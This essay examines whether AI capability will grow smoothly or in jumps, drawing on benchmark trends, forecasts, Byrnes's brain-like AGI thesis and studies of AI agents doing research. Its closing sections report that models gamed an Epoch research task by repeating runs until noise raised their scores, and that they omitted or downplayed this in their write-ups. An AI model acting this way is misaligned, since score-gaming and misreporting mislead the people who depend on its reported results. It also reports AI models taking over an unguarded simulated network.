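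Measuring how long a leader stays ahead requires only a ranking of models, not a unit of capability. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, was the first model from another company to beat o1-mini, about four months later. Google passed o1 in three and a half months. The new method was an important discovery, but it did not leave one developer far ahead of the rest for long.

### Measures that moved abruptly

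Other measures changed much more suddenly, which bears on an old dispute. In the comments that Astral Codex Ten collected, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from that trend at what point a model would become useful. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists were playing a shell game by pointing to smooth underlying trends while the abilities people care about changed abruptly. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict such abilities too, including how many jobs AI does and how much people pay for it.

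The Remote Labor Index is close to what Christiano had in mind. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out in September.

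The score doubled in about two months, but whether that was a jump depends on the earlier trend. A straight line from 2.5% to Astra's 21% rises by 1.8 points a month and would reach about 25% in November, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly nine months ahead. The score had already doubled three times in under a year, however, and on that exponential trend Fable 5.2 was only about one month ahead. The two earlier scores are too few to show which trend is right. The exponential better matches how success on long projects usually rises, though it cannot continue past 100%. If Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had already scored above 21%, the step to Fable 5.2 was smaller still.

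The most abrupt result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangerous abilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended.

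Steady improvement at each step of a long task cannot easily explain this. In the earlier 50-step example, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step almost always fails. To succeed 95% of the time, it would need to be right 99.9% of the time at each step, a hundredfold drop in its error rate. A more likely explanation is that Astra could recover from its mistakes, or that it had one ability it needed to reach the network.

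However, breaking into the network is a single task, and success on a single task often switches from never to always. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near the model's time horizon, where its average success rate was about half. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. As with the separate abilities of language models, many such switches can add up to a smooth average, and the gradual view is usually about the average. That view is less reassuring to someone worried about one particular task, such as breaking into a well-protected network.

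### Faster than expected

Yudkowsky and Christiano made one bet that has since been settled, on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

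Yudkowsky thought this outcome at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so it doubles the odds in favour of the views behind his forecast. That is a modest change, and the outcome is better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Two companies then reached gold in the same month with the same score. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two men struggled to find anything to bet on because Yudkowsky expected progress to look fairly steady until very near the end.

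Forecasters have generally underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on many subjects, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

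None of this requires a jump, because a forecast can fail badly even when each system is only slightly better than the last. A forecaster who assumes that time horizons double every 196 days, as they did over the long run, would expect them to grow 3.6-fold in a year. If they really double every 89 days, they grow 17-fold, and the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly five even though every model is exactly on the 89-day trend.

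Several models in a row that each beat the old trend slightly can make a forecast as wrong as one model that beats it by a lot. Cotra's forecast is an example. In January 2026, she expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too low. But by the calculation above, Opus 4.6 was probably only about one to a few months ahead of trend.

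These errors count against one version of the gradual view, the idea that smooth progress gives people plenty of time to see what is coming, because most people misjudged trends that were fairly smooth.

### Whether any threshold brings sudden effects

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, go further than most gradualists. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, because AI changes an economy only as people build products around it, reorganise their work and rewrite their rules, all of which happens at a human pace. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable to everyone who saw it. They also distinguish an AI's capability, which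 depends on its design, from its power, which depends on what people let it control.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this. Experts disagree by years about when AGI arrived or will arrive, which would be odd if its arrival were as obvious as a nuclear explosion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, added work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which Kapoor said did not surprise him.

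Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd put the figure at $100 billion by July. People have adopted AI faster than careful forecasters expected. But revenue rose over many months, and $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's output, so this is stronger evidence against slow adoption than against gradual adoption.

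The simulated network is a harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan. Someone who wants to break into a computer system doesn't have to reorganise a business first, so a new ability could have effects on the day a model becomes available. OpenAI also acted on a capability threshold when it held Astra back for extra tests because of its hacking ability. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the simulation had no defenders, while real companies do, and those defenders can use the same models. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much damage such a model would do in practice.

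Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy so far, that does not refute the jump view, because Yudkowsky also expected little economic effect before AGI. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which is impressive but has almost no economic value. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on how slowly people adopt new technology, and an AI that could do its own research and run its own factories would not need people to adopt it.

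## A learning algorithm not yet found

Every AI in the record from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra is a language model or has one at its core. Someone could accept that record and still expect a jump because they think AGI will come from a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues for this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that language models will never become AGI and that it will come from another paradigm, meaning a basic way of building AI. He calls it "brain-like AGI" because he expects it to learn much as the human brain does. He expects it to reach superintelligence at most two years after it first does anything impressive. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

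### What the brain does differently

Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. People don't learn this way. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and tries to work out what he meant, while a language model would learn to say the same thing in the same situation. Imitation quickly gives AI powerful abilities, but Byrnes doubts that it can take AI far beyond what people already know.

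The brain can also work things out when there is nobody to imitate. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. A commenter on the essay pointed to a 2017 experiment in which groups of neural networks, given no human language, developed their own signals with consistent meanings. Those networks learned by trial and error, so the result fits Byrnes's distinction fairly well.

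He developed the point in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Over thousands of years, millions of people invented language, science and a world economy without outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models could do anything similar if someone sealed them in a box with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. The test is demanding, since no single person would pass it either, but it describes something that humanity has done and AI has not.

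He also thinks the brain's method must be fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome. In his view, a much better way of learning therefore exists, but nobody yet knows how it works.

The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but language models may already have the important parts of it. Another commenter said that Beren Millidge, who has worked on both brains and AI, believes machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets.

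### Little computing power and little further research

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AGI as clever and as fast as a person. He thinks training it would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so this means about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, could finish in

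$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 23 days. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

He also expects the research to take little work, guessing that between 0 and 30 person-years would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies reach superintelligence through language models.

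The difference comes mainly from imitation. A language model can pick up human-level answers from human text, but a brain-like system has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. Most of the difficulty therefore comes before the system is good enough to interest anyone. Byrnes thinks an algorithm that can reach human understanding by itself can keep improving. Its developers could also enlarge it, speed it up, make it more curious, and run many copies that share what they learn.

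Christiano's usual answer to such lists is that developers would use these advantages earlier, to make up for whatever the system did badly. Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage. But he argues that gradual progress requires an obstacle that takes years to remove and that, until then, keeps the AI from becoming superintelligent but not from doing impressive work, and he can't think of one. If developers did get stuck, he expects they could look up the answer in the roughly 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

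### Why trends would give no warning

If Byrnes is right, the trends in language models come from a different algorithm than the one that would produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling laws already differ between types of neural network, and he sees no reason why a very different learning method should follow any existing curve.

He also expects the new paradigm to look unimportant until shortly before it works. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that does well on a few benchmarks and has enthusiastic supporters but is one most people ignore. In the Liron interview, he compared language models to aeroplanes and the new paradigm to a rocket. Someone who invents a heat shield for a rocket has made real progress, but everyone ignores it because the heat shield doesn't improve aeroplanes or earn money.

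Weaker versions might never go on sale. If training is cheap, developers don't need early revenue to pay for it, and engineers would do better to spend months improving a weak version than preparing it for customers. Byrnes thinks a single training run could even take the new paradigm from irrelevant to superintelligent. That would be a jump in the strict sense, because there would be no finished system in between.

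### Whether someone would have found it already

One objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes conceded that large and profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but he gave counterexamples including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that even a short, elegant proof can be very hard to find.

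Suitcases are a poor comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The nuclear chain reaction is a better one because physicists could not have found it until they understood the nucleus, and AI researchers may also be missing some piece of understanding.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested in the same discussion that nobody has found the algorithm partly because experiments may have been too expensive. He put the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at very roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. Researchers have therefore only recently been able to afford many experiments on that scale. This explanation doesn't help Byrnes much, because his own estimate of $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations comes to about $13,000 at 2025 prices.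 A great many researchers could have afforded that for years, which makes it harder to explain why none of them has found the algorithm.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt also wrote the longest critical comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a bad version of the new algorithm well before they have a good one, and to make up for its weaknesses with more computing power. These figures show how much room they have:

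| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² |
| A human lifetime, by Greenblatt's estimate | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest runs that Greenblatt expected soon, as of 2025 | 10²⁷ |

A version a thousand times less efficient than the brain would need about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which a large AI company could afford. Greenblatt therefore expects such a company to have AI that does large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thinks developers could combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make its arrival more continuous with existing trends.

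Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He thinks a device in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said would get in the way of her understanding. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from what others say and do, and that developers only need to find some use for human data, not insert it into the brain's own algorithm.

They also disagree about how quickly a new system would pass through the human range. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best between hour 15 and hour 40. Greenblatt thinks this exaggerates the speed, partly because the strongest version was larger and trained for much longer. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard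 deviations of human ability by the time AI matches the best people. He measured the distance from skilled to strongly superhuman as 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would take

$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much.

Even that might not slow things down if Byrnes is right about how much compute is needed. Starting from $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a 38,000-fold increase gives about $8 \times 10^{26}$, which the largest companies could still reach. If the first working version needs $3 \times 10^{26}$, they would have almost no compute to spare, and further progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. So the size of the jump depends more on how inefficient the first useful version is than on how good the finished algorithm is.

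Another commenter argued that evolution could have produced the brain only through changes that each helped a little. If the brain's algorithm combines, say, 20 innovations, an AI with a few of them should already be useful, and finding the others could take years. A reply compared building such an AI to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through many cruder versions that worked, but a part-by-part copy of a modern one may not run until the last part is in place.

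Byrnes answered that each part may well be useful, but that a system with only some of them would not do anything language models can't already do. This is plausible for a system with a few of the 20 parts, but less plausible for one with 18 or 19, and a few steps near the end would be enough for the gradual view to be right.

Greenblatt nevertheless takes sudden progress seriously. He defined a huge jump as at least two years of overall AI progress, which he equated with about 400 times as much effective computing power (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware). He gave this a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before AI is wildly superhuman. He gave around a 3% chance to Byrnes's more extreme picture, in which a small team with little hardware goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks.

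### What earlier changes of paradigm did

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues against people who think that the need for a new paradigm puts AGI far in the future. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. In one common form, the chance that the wait exceeds $t$ years is

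$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T + t}.$$

The last advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind language models, came nine years earlier, so the formula gives a 25% chance of another within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning is 16 years old by his count, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

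This concerns when AGI arrives, but Alexander also addresses whether it would come as a jump. He says AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the ideas they already had. Progress would then resume where it left off, at the same rate.

Reasoning models, the most recent landmark on his own list, support only part of this. They began only moderately above the old trend, but progress then became more than twice as fast. AlphaGo began with a larger lead over earlier Go programs.

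Alexander also notes that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies, having now done it, could quickly give a new paradigm plenty of computing power. He uses this to argue that AGI need not be far off, but it also makes a jump more likely. The transformer's early versions were small because large computers for AI did not yet exist. A new algorithm could skip that stage, and its first large version might be far more capable than people expected from its small versions.

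The many alternatives to the transformer give Byrnes's critics better evidence. One commenter listed several quite different designs, including Mamba and RWKV, that roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it. This suggests that most of the gains come from scale and that design matters less than Byrnes thinks. He could reply that they all still learn by predicting text, so they don't test a different way of learning.

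### How far language models will have got by then

The better language models become, the more capable a new paradigm has to be to produce a jump. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that those programs were already quite good, and that the comparison therefore implies language models will do a large share of human work before anything replaces them. In that case, AI would already have changed the world a great deal before the new paradigm arrived.

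As language models improve, a rival algorithm could also go unnoticed for longer. Byrnes notes that a new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something language models can't. As that gets harder, researchers may develop the new algorithm further before anyone outside the field notices it, and it may then surpass language models by a wider margin.

Language models might find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, when he expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and code libraries. His example of a hard problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. The long wait for a proof supports his claim that good ideas can go undiscovered for generations, but AI's part in the proof makes his comparison with search engines hard to defend.

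### Byrnes on coding agents

By the time Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes, coding agents could do in half an hour what Shapira, a software engineer, said would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes had not installed one but believed the reports. He admitted language models had become more capable than he would have guessed, though he said he had never had a firm view on how far they would go.

He did stop saying that language models would "plateau", because chess programs have never stopped getting better at chess. He now says only that language models will always be weaker than people in certain respects. He attributed the progress in coding to the huge amount of code online and the billions of dollars that companies spend on specialised training data. He expected an agent to do worse than he would with an unpublished programming language that he had spent a year inventing.

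Byrnes thinks the training that produces reasoning models adds little to what imitation provides. He cited research which found that when these models answer correctly on the first attempt, the model before this training would usually have found the answer within a thousand attempts. That is a gain of $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, while he credits imitation with hundreds or thousands. He acknowledged that researchers outside the big companies may not know those companies' best methods. Even if the figure is right, ten bits can make something that works once in a thousand attempts work nearly every time, which matters a great deal to users.

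Shapira objected that "novelty" no longer marked much of a limit. All of mathematics uses the same few rules of inference, so in a sense every new proof resembles old ones. Once a language model manages a task, there is a real danger that people will count it as similar to the training data. Byrnes named a more definite limit. He thinks a model might invent a new mathematical concept but could not absorb it, work with it for months and then build further concepts on it. He still forecast a rapid takeoff.

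### Continual learning

The ability to keep learning in this way is called continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers train a model, freeze its parameters and then release it, so it learns nothing from its conversations with users, though it can still use whatever is in its current input. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay with a model and kept correcting it, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. It lost everything it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

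Giving the model notes from earlier sessions helps only partly. Patel (2025) compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Byrnes has proposed an experiment to test how much notes can help a language model. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not solve problems that go beyond the books. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and information moves through them in only one direction. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, all within those layers. It would have to start again for the next word because its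 parameters would not have changed. A student who spent weeks on the same books would no longer find the early chapters difficult.

One critic replied that the model can write explanations for itself as it goes. If an explanation of matrices suited what the model already knows, the lower layers might process it easily enough to leave the higher layers free for eigenvectors. Training could reward models for writing such explanations. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, which would be expensive, but it is one of the few proposed that could show which side is right.

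Developers have meanwhile made progress with simpler methods. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that save notes between sessions and summarise their own work when they run out of space. Newer models use such notes more sensibly. For example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentions it. The essay predicted that these methods would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In February 2026, researchers at the company Sakana AI trained a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model's parameters. This adds new information to the model without a long training run, though Byrnes said it was not what he meant by continual learning.

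Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. GPT-6 Astra still lacked lasting memory that September.

### Patel on whether the solution would be sudden

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem and expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solved it. Copies of such an AI could do every job in the economy and combine what they learned. He thought it might effectively become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithm. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

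He expected the solution itself to arrive gradually. Companies compete to release whatever they have, so he thought a broken early version would appear well before one that learned like a person. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* described one possible path, in which developers would retrain a model on its recent work every week, then every day, and replace this clumsy method with better ones as they found them.

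Greenblatt, replying to Patel, thought AI and people differ in degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs far more examples, but it is improving at both. He also thought an AI that learned as efficiently as the best people per unit of computation would immediately be vastly superhuman, because companies can already afford far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it learned that efficiently.

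By December, Patel had moved further towards the gradual view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to few-shot learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3. He expected a company to release something it called continual learning within a year, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected rivals to soon work out and copy the first version, as they had with earlier advances. He still accepted that a sudden, complete solution would decide the contest, but he did not expect one.

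He also expected diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. He suspected the total learned might follow a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, a thousand times as many copies would learn only about eight times as much.

Patel is probably right that continual learning will improve by degrees, but its effects could still rise steeply. Suppose an AI learns the same amount every week and forgets a fixed share of what it already knew. If it forgets 10% a week, it never holds more than ten weeks' worth of learning. At 5% the limit is 20 weeks, and at 1% it is 100. An AI that could hold ten weeks' worth might be little better than one with good notes, while one that could hold 100 might do jobs that take people years to master. Anyone who measured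 the rate of forgetting could predict this rise. It would be a jump only if one new system cut that rate by a large factor.

### What would count against each view

Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to plan a company, found it and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. If one did, or if one mastered linear algebra from textbooks after training that excluded the subject, his main premise would be wrong. His forecast of a jump would also be weaker if a brain-like algorithm appeared but spent several years as a useful, mediocre product.

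It would be evidence against the gradual view if a little-known algorithm overtook the best language models at most kinds of work within one or two versions, especially if a small group had built it with little hardware. Weaker evidence would be a long period in which language models kept improving at short tasks but made no progress on work that requires months of accumulated learning, despite much larger training runs and better memory. That would suggest that language models were missing an ingredient.

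The steady progress of language models is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects that progress to continue until another paradigm overtakes them. The range of tasks they can now do is stronger evidence against it, since each new ability leaves fewer things that only a different algorithm could do.

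## AI systems that do AI research

Language models increasingly do AI research. If AI speeds up the work of building its successors, it could cause a jump in capability without anyone discovering a new paradigm. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

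Good's machine is well past AGI, so his argument concerns what happens after AGI arrives. People now call the process recursive self-improvement and expect it to start earlier, because an AI can be good at AI research without being good at everything. AI Impacts notes that the feedback could begin well before anyone recognises AI as generally human-level. It adds that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last. But if the steps sped up enough, outside observers could hardly tell the difference.

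AI Impacts doubted that AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress enough to cause a sudden jump in capability. Positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. For example, computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing explosive progress.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

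A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. Call the amount of useful thinking the company gets from its chips the quality of its software. When quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort. The model combines these effects in one number, $r$, which is how many times quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles:

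$$S = R^{\,r}$$

Here $S$ is software quality and $R$ is total effort, and both start at 1. To double quality, the company has to multiply its total effort by $2^{1/r}$. Its AI now works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the one before. That factor is below 1 if $r$ is above 1, and above 1 if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go as follows:

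| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| **Total** | **about 34 months** | **5 years** | **31 years** |

When $r$ is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, because there is some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and $r$ must fall as software approaches that limit. When $r$ is 0.5, AI keeps improving itself, but soon too slowly to matter. Nobody knows the true value for AI research. Estimates rely on poor records of how much effort went into past progress, and researchers disagree about whether $r$ is above or below 1.

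As with Soares's steeper curves, the size of any jump depends on how often the company finishes a system. Suppose $r$ is 2 and the company finishes a system every six months. The system it finishes in month 36 is 2.3 doublings better than the one before. At the original pace of one doubling a year, that improvement would have taken 2.3 years instead of six months, so the jump is 1.8 years. But the previous system was already about 1.3 doublings better than its own predecessor, and extrapolating from that pace gives a jump of only about five months.

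### Davidson's gap

This model assumes that AI does all the research from the start, so it leaves out the period when AI does only part of it. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled that period in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

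*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a best guess that training AI able to do 100% of tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI able to do 20%. The forecast depends on the size of this gap. The framework interpolates the requirements in between, so AI takes over more tasks as training runs grow. Some of those tasks are in hardware and software research, which then goes faster. Investors also spend more as AGI gets closer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the framework predicts, with all of this included, about three years from 20% to 100%, and clearly superhuman AI within another year.

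Greenblatt's figure of 400-fold growth in effective computing power for two years of progress implies 20-fold growth a year. At that rate, even if AI gave no help with research, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about three years, a 100-fold gap about 18 months, and a threefold gap about four months. If the gap were threefold, one model might be able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and its successor all of them.

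If only a small increase in training inputs separated AI that can do 20% of the work from AI that can do all of it, the change would be close to a jump, even if those inputs had grown exactly on trend. If AI had taken ten years to reach the first 20%, the remaining 80 points would equal 40 years of progress at that rate. A wide gap would leave room for many models in between, each able to do more of the work than the last.

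Some evidence suggests that the gap is wide. The emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues collected appeared across a 28,000-fold range of computing power. But most of those abilities were exercises such as adding numbers, and the computing power needed for different jobs could vary less.

Davidson's model also assumes that enough effective computing power will eventually automate every task. Byrnes would reject this, since he thinks language models lack an ingredient that scaling will not supply. If he is right, AI could stall after automating some tasks, then suddenly become able to do the rest when someone finds the ingredient. The model is better at showing what partial automation would do if the remaining tasks were automated one after another. In that case, AGI would arrive sooner because AI had helped to build it, but earlier systems would already be doing most of the work.

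### How much of the research AI does

By 2026, AI companies were using AI throughout their research. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures, which showed that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

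OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the final stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder describes the instructions as fairly underspecified, so Sol had to work out much of the job itself. A stronger model training a weaker one is not yet recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to help build something better than itself.

Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude. It added that Claude handled the incremental work between major paradigm changes, and that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. The percentage is hard to interpret because decisions differ in importance. A research project may involve hundreds of choices about what to try next and only one about whether the project is worth doing.

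A better test is whether progress has sped up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps researchers to design, train and debug its successors. He did not claim that this process runs by itself (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026), and he said full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that agents control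 part of the lab's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how large that part is.

Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be contributing a great deal while barely keeping progress at its old rate. AI's effect may also have grown since October. Still, the report deserves more weight because it addressed the speed of research directly, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches in an interview.

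Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks is weak evidence of acceleration, because the models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive generations. The first of them, Argon, also did not lead Epoch's index. It scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and below both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

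### Giving AI a whole research project

Company figures combine the contributions of AI and the people working with it. Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a research question to answer on their own.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

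The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. The bigger problem was that they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

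Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

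Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The task had a score, which makes partial success easier to see. Neither model had seen the published technique or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

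GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them better scores. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably described the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the obstacle was partly a lack of good ideas and partly that the models could not reliably carry out a good idea even when they had one.

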